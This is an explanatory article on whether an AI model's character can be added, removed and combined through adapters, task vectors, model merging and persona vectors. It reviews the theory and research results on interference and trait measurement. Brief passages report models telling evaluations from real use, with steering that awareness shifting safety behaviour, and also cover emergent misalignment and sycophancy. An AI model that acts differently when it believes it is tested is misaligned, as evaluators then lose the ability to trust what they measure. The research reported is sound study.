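# Can an AI model's character be added, removed and combined as a separate part? Adapters, task vectors, model merging and persona vectors

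## What it would mean for character to be a separate part

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people who use them soon notice that each has a character, meaning a manner, with traits and apparent values, that persists across conversations on unrelated subjects. Developers shape this character through training. Researchers have also found ways to change it that take less computation. They train a small add-on, add or subtract the differences between two models, blend whole models together, or shift a model's internal state while it runs. Each method treats character as if it were a separate part that a developer can add or remove. But a method can change a model's character without isolating it, so being able to change character this way doesn't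 show that it is a separate part.

In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers craft model personalities, Lambert recounts two episodes that show why this question matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users absurdly and encourage their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying customers in about a day. If character were a separate part, OpenAI could have removed the flattery from the April update and kept the rest, and in August it could have given GPT-5 the manner of GPT-4o. It could also have inspected the part before release. If character is not separate, any repair to it changes the whole model, and everything else the model does needs testing again.

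A trait is separable to the extent that a developer can scale it, change it without changing anything else, combine it with other traits, remove it, and move it to another model.

### Weights, activations and training

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. A large model has billions of them, arranged in grids called matrices. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. To process text, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with other steps in between. The intermediate results are called activations. The model computes new activations for every token, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

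Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it instead of replacing it, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives as the origin of the name. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for the possible next tokens. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows Meta's LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Because the layers change the stream by addition, a researcher can also change it by adding other numbers to the list.

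In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a base model from Meta with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that has been trained further, gives the name and the dates of office, then stops. This further training, on smaller and more carefully chosen data, is called fine-tuning. Post-training is the collective name for the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Character training is fine-tuning meant to give a model a chosen character, usually from a written description.

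All these stages act on the same weights. Full fine-tuning may change all of them, and nothing in the procedure reserves any for character. If character turns out to be separable, that is a result of training that nobody designed.

### Manner, traits and values

A trait is one describable disposition, such as agreeableness or sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). A persona is a pattern of traits that a model presents as one character. Manner is how a model expresses itself, including its warmth, its jokes and the length of its answers. Values show in what a model does when two good things conflict, or when a user asks for help with something harmful.

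Lambert defines character training as work on a model's personality, values "and/or" manner, so it can change one of these without the others. In an example from Lambert's book, a user asks several versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, where to buy steroids. All of them refuse, but in different ways. The original declines in one short sentence, the sarcastic version brings up Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the poetic version talks of rivers carving stone.

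The manner changed a great deal, but the decision stayed the same. A researcher who scored only tone would have recorded a thorough change of character. A model could also keep its friendly tone while its choices deteriorated, which would be worse, and the same measurement would miss it. One prompt is thin evidence, and the refusals may come from earlier safety training that the new personas never disturbed. Still, the example shows that measuring tone is not enough to establish whether a model's values have changed.

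### Four operations

The small add-on is an adapter, and the usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W. Freeze it, and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α a constant that sets the strength. Matrix A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B spreads those back out to full width, so the adapter can move the output in at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, which means that the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

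A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers (4,096 × 16 for B and 16 × 4,096 for A), or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. A developer can switch versions by subtracting one adapter's BA from the weights and adding another's.

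A task vector needs no special training set-up. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

Here θ stands for all the weights. Adding the vector to a model gives θ + λτ, where λ is the scaling coefficient, the number that multiplies a component before addition. A negative λ subtracts the vector. A safety vector is a τ meant to hold what safety training changed. An adapter is in effect a tightly restricted task vector, since (α/r)BA is exactly the difference between the new matrix and the old one.

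Model merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum,

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

with coefficients that add up to 1. *Model soups* (2022) made the idea popular by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model, which often beat the best single version at no extra running cost. If all the models started from the same weights θ₀, a line of algebra turns the sum into θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + … + wₙτₙ. A merge is therefore the starting model plus a share of everybody's task vector. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses this second form and lets the coefficients take any value.

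The persona vector belongs to activations. A researcher prompts a model to show a trait, prompts it again to show the opposite, and records the residual stream at one layer during both sets of answers. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h with the opposite)

To steer the model, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at every token it generates, where α is a scaling coefficient unrelated to the α in LoRA. This is called activation steering. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

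### Five tests

For an adapter, a task vector or a persona vector to count as a separate piece of character, it should pass these:

1. Dose: more of the component gives more of the trait.
2. Selectivity: other traits and abilities stay put.
3. Composition: two components together give both effects.
4. Removal: subtracting the component takes the trait away and nothing else.
5. Portability: the component works in another model.

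A component can fail the dose test because the model already shows the trait strongly. A model that is already thoroughly helpful, for example, has little room to become more so. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered 53 traits in two open models and made a separate category for traits that scored at least 70 out of 100 before any steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. If a trait starts low and still does not move, either the component does not carry it or other training suppresses it. Passing the test proves little, because a component that raises flattery and dishonesty together passes for both.

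That is why selectivity matters more. If other traits change along with the target trait, either the model uses some of the same mechanisms for all of them or the training examples taught them together, and it takes further experiments to tell which. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

Composition fails when adding one component changes the effect of another, which is called interference. Zeng and colleagues compare each trait's score under joint steering with its score when steered alone. They call a pair destructive if both scores drop by more than 20 points, dominant if only one does, and constructive if neither does. Small enough changes to a network have roughly proportional effects, which gives some reason to hope that the effects of separate edits will add together, but character edits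 are not necessarily small.

The most important condition in the removal test is that nothing else is removed. About 4.8% of the texts that Ilharco and colleagues drew from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, were toxic. Training the model directly against toxic text brought this to zero, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary writing, rose from 16.4 to over ten billion, so the training had also ruined the model. Subtracting a task vector for toxicity instead reduced the toxic share to 0.8% and raised perplexity only to 16.9.

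Some successes in adding or removing a trait are guaranteed by arithmetic, so they are not evidence that character is a separate part. Removing an adapter that a developer has just added restores the old model exactly, whatever the adapter did, because W never changed. Likewise, adding a task vector to its own starting model with λ = 1 rebuilds the fine-tuned model. Removal is a meaningful test when the trait came from somewhere else, such as the model's original post-training, or when other components have been added since.

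A character stored as weight changes can be added only to a model with the same architecture, because the weights are added position by position. The two models usually also need a shared pretrained starting point, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes as perhaps the most critical condition for merging. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the weight in a given position can have a different role in each. A component that works only among descendants of one checkpoint is more like a software patch than a separate part. It may still be very useful to its developer, but a GPT-4o character of this kind would have worked in GPT-5 only if the two models shared an ancestor.

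### How researchers measure a trait

All five tests need a score for the trait, and there are three common ways to get one.

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure a model's character. Most come from human psychology and cover the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well general personality statements describe it. Scores shift with the wording and the answer format, and *FATE-5* (2026) adds that the items may already be in the pretraining data. The main weakness is that the answers predict behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions rarely predicted what they did in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in 25 models, even with scenarios written to match the statements.

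The gap between models' self-reports and their behavior doesn't seem to arise just because human personality terms suit models poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and the gap remained. Self-reports correlated at .09 with how 151 people rated the models' answers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

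Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, partly defend questionnaires. Even in people, broad traits seldom correlate with specific acts above about .20. When they asked models about one specific behaviour and tested it in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of .40 across three tasks, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But for sycophancy, the correlation collapsed when the questions and the test were in separate conversations. A component that raises a model's agreeableness score may therefore have changed only how the model describes itself.

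An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a typical setup, with one score from 0 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence, because strong enough steering can turn text into nonsense. Judges' scores match human opinion far better than questionnaires do, with a correlation of .51 in Contreras. In *PERSONA* (2026), judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave higher trait scores as the steering coefficient rose.

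Judges respond to surface features, and they may share the same biases, in which case their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Some older problems have faded. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges, though it tested only one set-up. Tone is a bigger problem for studying character, because a judge swayed by tone is poorly suited to telling a change of manner from a change of values. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone. The accuracy of a typical "typed decision model", a cheap judge that returns probabilities and no text, fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary LLM judges of 2026 were less biased overall, but both kinds tended to fail on the same prompts.

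To study a model's values, researchers prefer to observe its choices under pressure. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on about 3,000 high-stakes dilemmas in which two of 16 values conflict, such as truthfulness and protection, and ranked the values by which ones won. They then compared this ranking with the one each model gave when asked about the values in the abstract. The match depended heavily on which answers were allowed. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about .2 to about .7 once the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many gave little else, and the match fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a firm preference when it has none.

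Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts of both to 12 models, which separated them with scores from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence that this changes their behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which steering a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-relevant behaviour. It also cites work in which inserting thoughts about being tested into a model's written reasoning, or deleting them, had at most small effects on its answers. Comparing one model with and without a component cancels some of the error that test recognition could cause, unless the component also changes how readily the model recognises a test.

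## Theory of when weight changes add and when they interfere

Developers were combining models by weight arithmetic before they had a theory of why it worked. Song and Zheng trace the practice to work in 2018 that averaged checkpoints from a single training run. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues averaged models from separate runs instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on one image-recognition task, varying settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). They then considered the models from best to worst, keeping each one only if including it did not lower the average's accuracy on held-out images. They kept five models, whose average beat the best single model by about 0.7 percentage points.

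All 72 models had learned the same task, so there was little to reconcile. Ilharco and colleagues went on to combine changes from different tasks. Their task arithmetic has three operations:

- Addition: τ_A + τ_B should give a model that can do both tasks.
- Negation: −τ_A should make a model forget task A.
- Analogy: if A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should help with task D, even without training data for D.

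With eight image tasks, adding two vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Negating the vectors for unwanted tasks cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on a general image test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, the same drop as with a random vector of the same size. Analogy was used to build a model that could tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones without any labelled Yelp reviews. The method took a vector from labelled Amazon reviews, added one from unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from unlabelled Amazon text. A mid-sized model built this way scored 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon training alone and 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp reviews.

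### Why effects add, and the term that spoils it

Take one prompt and some smooth score f of the model's answer, such as its warmth. Add two task vectors to the starting weights θ₀, at strengths a and b. Expanding f around θ₀ gives

f(θ₀ + aτ₁ + bτ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + a g·τ₁ + b g·τ₂ + ½a² τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½b² τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + ab τ₁ᵀHτ₂

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast f changes as each weight moves, and H is the Hessian, which records how moving one weight alters the effect of moving another. The two terms with g are the first-order effects, and they simply add. The terms with a² and b² bend each component's own dose curve, but each involves only one component, so they add too. Only the last term contains both. Subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect and what remains, up to higher-order terms, is

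interference ≈ ab τ₁ᵀHτ₂

This cross term arises because a network applies its matrices one after another. If one component adds Δ₁ to a matrix and the other adds Δ₂ to the next, the product (W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) contains Δ₂Δ₁, which neither component produces alone.

An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose that two components at strengths a and b change a model's warmth by

warmth = 2a + 0.2b − 0.8ab

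The first component, applied at strength a, adds warmth. The second, applied at strength b, targets something else, say conciseness, but by itself also makes the model very slightly warmer. At full strength (a = b = 1), adding the separate effects predicts a warmth gain of 2.2, but the actual gain is 1.4. At half strength, the predicted gain is 1.1 and the actual gain is 0.9. Halving both strengths quarters the interference, from 0.8 to 0.2, but it also halves the separate effects, including the warmth the developer wanted. The second component's effect also depends on the strength of the first. It raises warmth when a is below 0.25 and lowers it when a is above 0.25, so testing it alone would show it adding warmth, even though it reduces warmth in the full-strength combination.

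Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles) and guessed that this is why they combine so well. Orthogonality probably helps, but because the cross term τ₁ᵀHτ₂ contains H, it can be nonzero even when τ₁·τ₂ = 0. The two components in the matrix example interfere even though they change entirely different weights and are therefore orthogonal.

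The same curvature explains why merging needs a shared starting point. Song and Zheng give a bound for two trained models. The loss (training error) of their average can exceed the average of their losses by at most

(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L caps how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the bound, and models that start from one checkpoint usually stay close together. *Model soups* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an average of weights with an average of the models' outputs, which costs more to run because every model has to process every input. The difference in loss depends partly on the loss's second derivative along the line between the models. The approximation tracked the measured differences well except at the highest learning rate, where the models had moved far from their start. A developer who plans to merge character components therefore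 has a reason to train each one gently.

### Weight disentanglement

Small changes can't be the whole explanation, because task arithmetic also works where the first-order expansion fails. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identified the property that it does need. A model is weight disentangled for a set of tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + … + aₙτₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; a₁τ₁) + … + gₙ(x; aₙτₙ)

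where gₜ is zero for every input x outside task t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the tasks. On a photograph of a car, only the car vector has any effect. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the model behaves as it did before.

Neither linearity nor disentanglement implies the other. In a linear model, doubling a task vector doubles its effect. Disentanglement requires only that the effect of a₁τ₁ stay within its own task, so the effect can vary nonlinearly with a₁. A linear model is not disentangled if the car vector also changes how the model classifies handwritten digits.

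To separate the two, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its first-order expansion and applied the same task vectors. In the smallest model, adding eight vectors had raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. The linearised copy reached only 57.1%, so the nonlinear part of the network contributed to the gain. But the linearised copy kept a larger share of its own single-task accuracy, which means its tasks interfered less. Fine-tuning the linearised network from the outset gave both high accuracy and low interference, with an average of 76.5%. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller in the largest model (88.5% against 85.1%), which is some reason to expect this method to help less at the scale of current language models.

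They also measured disentanglement error, which is how often adding one task's vector changes a prediction on the other task. It was low near the starting weights and rose once both coefficients passed 1. Disentanglement came from pretraining. Networks trained from random weights could learn the tasks one at a time, with an average accuracy of 48.5% in the smallest model, but adding their task vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as no training.

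Two papers try to explain what causes weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the existing definition describes the outcome without explaining its cause. It proves that a single condition produces both disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors. That condition can't be enforced directly, so the paper's method, OrthoReg, promotes orthogonality instead. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that a wide enough transformer stays nearly linear during fine-tuning, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its width. If the functions that the model can learn from two tasks are also orthogonal, disentanglement follows. They stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their tests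 on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, addition still worked for tasks with correlated vectors. Their theorem is hard to reconcile with the CLIP result, where fine-tuning was not linear. Both could be right if the CLIP models were not wide enough for the theorem to apply, but then the theorem may be of little use for predicting how any particular model behaves.

A more basic difficulty for character is that disentanglement assumes the tasks have separate inputs, as cars and digits do. Warmth and honesty can both show in the answer to the same question, so two vectors that each change that answer violate the definition, regardless of any measured interference. A developer wants a weaker property, that each component changes its own trait score and that these changes add. These theorems don't establish that property, and success at merging image tasks is only indirect evidence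 for it.

### Repairing a merge

Some interference is visible in the task vectors themselves. One vector may raise a weight that another lowers, so averaging them leaves that weight close to its original value. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found these sign conflicts even between two models, and found more as the number of models grew. It also found that, across eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of a task vector's entries by magnitude worked about as well as keeping all of them.

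TIES uses both findings. It trims the small entries from each vector, elects a sign for every weight by adding up what remains, and then averages only the entries that agree with the elected sign. Here it merges two invented vectors of three weights, keeping two entries of each:

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second vector | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
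| First vector, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second vector, trimmed | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sum, which sets the sign | 1.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| TIES merge | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Plain average, for comparison | 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

For the third weight, plain averaging makes two large changes nearly cancel, whereas TIES keeps the larger one in full and discards the other. TIES then multiplies the merged vector by a scaling coefficient and adds the result to the starting weights.

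On T5-large, a text model from Google, TIES averaged 76.9%, against 73.3% for plain task arithmetic and 88.8% for separate fine-tuned models, so most of the gap remained. It did worse than task arithmetic on the smaller T5-base with fixed settings and no tuning data. TIES also chooses the sign of each merged weight by the size of the changes, regardless of what the weight does. If a large change for humour opposes a smaller one for honesty, the merged model keeps only the humour change at that weight.

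Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thin the vectors at random. Their method, DARE, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten survives, at ten times its size. The average value of an entry δ is then

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each number a matrix computes is a sum over thousands of such entries, so the errors largely cancel and the output stays close to what it was. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% did noticeable damage. DARE also works only when the changes are small. It worked after ordinary fine-tuning, which moved weights by less than about 0.002, but failed after further pretraining, which moved them by around 0.03.

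Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE reduces interference because thinned vectors overlap less. At p = 0.9, two vectors both keep a given entry only 1% of the time. But the two random drops are independent, so thinning doesn't change the average of τ₁ᵀHτ₂, the second-order interference term in the expansion. DARE still often helps in practice, including in an experiment that merges five personality traits.

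Merging adapters brings a further complication, because an adapter stores its change as two factors, B and A, and there are two ways to average them. Shrink each factor to a single number. The first adapter has B = 1 and A = 4, so its change is 4. The second has B = 3 and A = 2, so its change is 6. Averaging the products gives 5. Averaging the factors first gives B = 2 and A = 3, whose product is 6. In general,

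½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the last two products pair one adapter's input side with the other's output side, a combination that nobody trained. Averaging factors also distorts the dose. Multiplying both factors by one half leaves a quarter of the change, and multiplying both by −1 leaves the change as it was, so subtraction is impossible. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use factor averaging for their main method but switch to exact products for a rival method that needs negative coefficients. A study that reports a failed adapter merge should therefore specify which average it used, since the failure may lie in the averaging and not in the traits.

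### What a weighted merge cannot reach

A weighted merge can only recombine its parents' weight changes, however well it handles interference. The merged weights are θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + … + wₙτₙ, so the change from θ₀ always lies in the span of the parents' task vectors, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. If making a model candid required a change outside that span, no choice of coefficients would make the merged model candid.

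The span is tiny compared with the space of weights. Shen and colleagues trained 29 adapters to summarise radiology reports, each rewarded for a different quality, on a model with about 2 billion weights. The merging coefficients must add up to 1, so only 28 can be chosen freely. Such a small span can still be useful. They inferred the coefficients from 100 choices between pairs of outputs by a simulated user, who preferred the resulting model to an equal-weight merge in 91.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. On story writing the figure was only 64.3%. They also point out that knowing exactly how much a user values each quality doesn't guarantee the right merge, because a coefficient of 0.3 need not produce three tenths of the behaviour.

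The argument limits the merged model's weights, not its behaviour. Because a network is nonlinear, a model whose weights lie between those of its two parents may behave in a way that neither parent does, and the cross term is one way this can happen. The argument also does not cover every kind of merge. The TIES result (0.7, 0, −0.6) is not a weighted sum of its two input vectors, and the mixed products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ lie outside the span of the adapters' own changes. For a plain weighted merge, the limit on the weights is exact, and any change outside the parents' span needs new training or another parent.

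### Why a working vector need not be the trait

Suppose that a vector passes every practical test, so that adding it reliably makes a model more agreeable. It is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. Adding a small vector αv to the activations at one layer changes the scores for the next token by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of first derivatives. If some other vector u has Ju = 0, then

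J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u have the same effect. Any multiple of u would do as well, which makes infinitely many vectors that no test of outputs can tell apart.

They tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion, using five traits, including politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector had an average effect size of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, where anything below 0.2 counts as negligible. They also extracted each vector a second way, as the direction in which the activations vary most. The two versions often pointed in quite different directions, but the effect sizes between them stayed below 0.27.

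The experiments are weaker than the argument. Most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions do very little, so the first test would probably give the same result even if each trait had one true direction. In the second test, two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54, where −1 is exactly opposite) and gave nearly the same results. Non-identifiability could explain this, but so could neither vector having much effect on sentiment. The proof also has a gap, because J changes from prompt to prompt, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

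Despite these objections, two components can look unrelated and do the same thing, and DARE also shows this for weights. Suppose DARE is applied twice to one task vector, each time randomly dropping entries with probability p = 0.9. Both copies work about as well as the original, but by simple arithmetic the expected cosine between them is about 0.1, so they are nearly orthogonal. This weakens any argument that two traits are separate because their vectors are orthogonal. It also means that a vector can be used to control a trait well without showing how the model represents it.

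### A linear theory of persona vectors

The most direct theoretical case for treating traits as parts that add comes from Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, who argue that the changes a persona makes to activations are approximately linear. Their theory makes two main assumptions:

1. For a small enough push δ to the activations, a trait's score changes in proportion to how far δ points along that trait's direction. The error is at most a constant times ‖δ‖².
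2. Training a model into a persona mainly amplifies whatever its activations already have along the trait's direction. Anything else it changes is small.

The theorems also assume that each persona vector, added alone, brings its own trait close to the maximum score. The effect of adding two vectors then depends on the cosine c between their directions. If both have length 1 and are added at strengths 1 and λ, the activations move by 1 + λc along the first direction and λ + c along the second. When c = 0.5, λ = 0.5 is enough to express both traits fully, because the movements are 1.25 and 1. When c = −0.5, λ = 1 moves the activations by only 0.5 along each direction, and raising λ to 1.5 increases the second movement to 1 but reduces the first to 0.25. Ma and colleagues prove that for opposed traits no value of λ expresses both fully. By the same geometry, subtracting a trait leaves an orthogonal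 one intact but removes part of an aligned one.

The effects here add exactly, with no cross term, but composition can still fail because the two directions overlap. A failed combination therefore has two possible causes, overlap and interference, which call for different remedies. Scaling both vectors down reduces interference relative to their effects, but overlap stays in proportion at any scale. In the linear model, a developer could overcome the opposition in the example by doubling both vectors, which gives 1 on each, but the first assumption doesn't cover larger changes.

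A third theorem extends the span argument to activations. If a new trait's direction lies almost entirely within the span of the Big Five directions, some weighted sum of those five vectors will produce it. The theorem assumes the five directions are orthogonal, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trait directions can be correlated.

The first assumption already contains much of the linearity that the theory is meant to justify, so the theorems are best read as showing what follows if that assumption holds. The main experiments test a way of scoring personality from activations rather than the theorems themselves. This method was steadier than the alternatives. When the questions changed, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's openness score had a standard deviation of 0.82 with this method, compared with 1.09 when a judge scored its free answers. The theory applies to small pushes and may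 not cover the steering strengths that developers use. Zeng and colleagues steered 171 pairs of traits with a coefficient of 2.5 on each vector, and in some pairs both traits collapsed.

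## Experiments that train one adapter per trait

Most of the evidence that weight changes can be added together comes from tasks such as classifying images. To test this on character, a researcher can train a separate adapter for each trait, then scale, invert and combine the adapters and see how the model behaves. This requires a training method that reliably gives a model a chosen character. AI companies had such methods but had not published the full details. In November 2025, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training*, and other researchers have since adapted it to single traits.

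### The training method

Each character starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One line for a humorous persona is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution as standing instructions and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model that will acquire the character, answers the same prompts without any instructions. Each prompt then has a preferred answer from the teacher and a rejected answer from the student.

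The student trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β[d(y₊) − d(y₋)]), with d(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the student gave to answer y before training, π(y|x) is its probability now, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, helps control how far the student moves from where it started. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The constitution does not appear in the training data, so the student must learn the character from the answers.

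Next, the student writes training data about its own character. It writes 10,000 reflections, a thousand for each of ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The student then trains on these 12,000 transcripts, which supply details of the character that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The preference training and the transcript training each produce a rank-64 adapter, and Maiya and colleagues merge the two into one.

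They made 11 personas this way, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones, for three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The refusals about steroids in Lambert's book come from this set.

### How far the personas change a model

Because self-reports predict behaviour poorly, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits models chose to adopt. They gave a model a real user's prompt and told it to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen. A judge read the answer and decided which trait the model had picked. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they ranked the traits with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

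The method therefore gave three different models much the same character. Each model had its own separately trained adapter, so this isn't portability in the sense of the five tests. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so the models may have converged partly on its version of each trait.

The constitutions describe only wanted behaviour, but the models also learned to avoid the opposite traits. For example, the loving persona and the flourishing persona, which puts humanity's interests first, both came to avoid arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that a model learns the spirit of its constitution. This helps a developer who wants a coherent character, but is less helpful for changing a single trait, because a persona adapter changes many traits at once. This experiment can't show whether those traits could have changed separately.

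To test how well the personas held up, the researchers added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas each answer expressed. The adapters preserved the personas best on average. Models given their persona through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

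In a second test, the original model answered first and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". After preference training alone, the classifier recognised the persona in that second answer with F1 scores of 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma (F1 is a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). Adding the self-written transcripts raised these to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand (0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma). Other settings might have done better, especially for Qwen, which weakens the comparison between steering and the adapters. A judge found the adapters' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. The adapters won against system prompts about nine times in ten for Llama and Qwen, but only 57% of the time for Gemma.

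Resisting instructions is also easier than resisting further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that character training could slow later training that rewarded contrary behaviour, but did not stop the model from learning it.

Maiya and colleagues checked three of the personas on five standard tests of ability. Two of these are MMLU, which covers knowledge of many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The scores are percentages:

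| Persona | Llama, MMLU | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4 | 45.9 | 74.1 | 54.7 | 60.6 | 43.9 |
| Flourishing | 64.1 | 42.9 | 74.2 | 47.9 | 59.5 | 44.5 |
| Loving | 65.3 | 45.4 | 74.4 | 47.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
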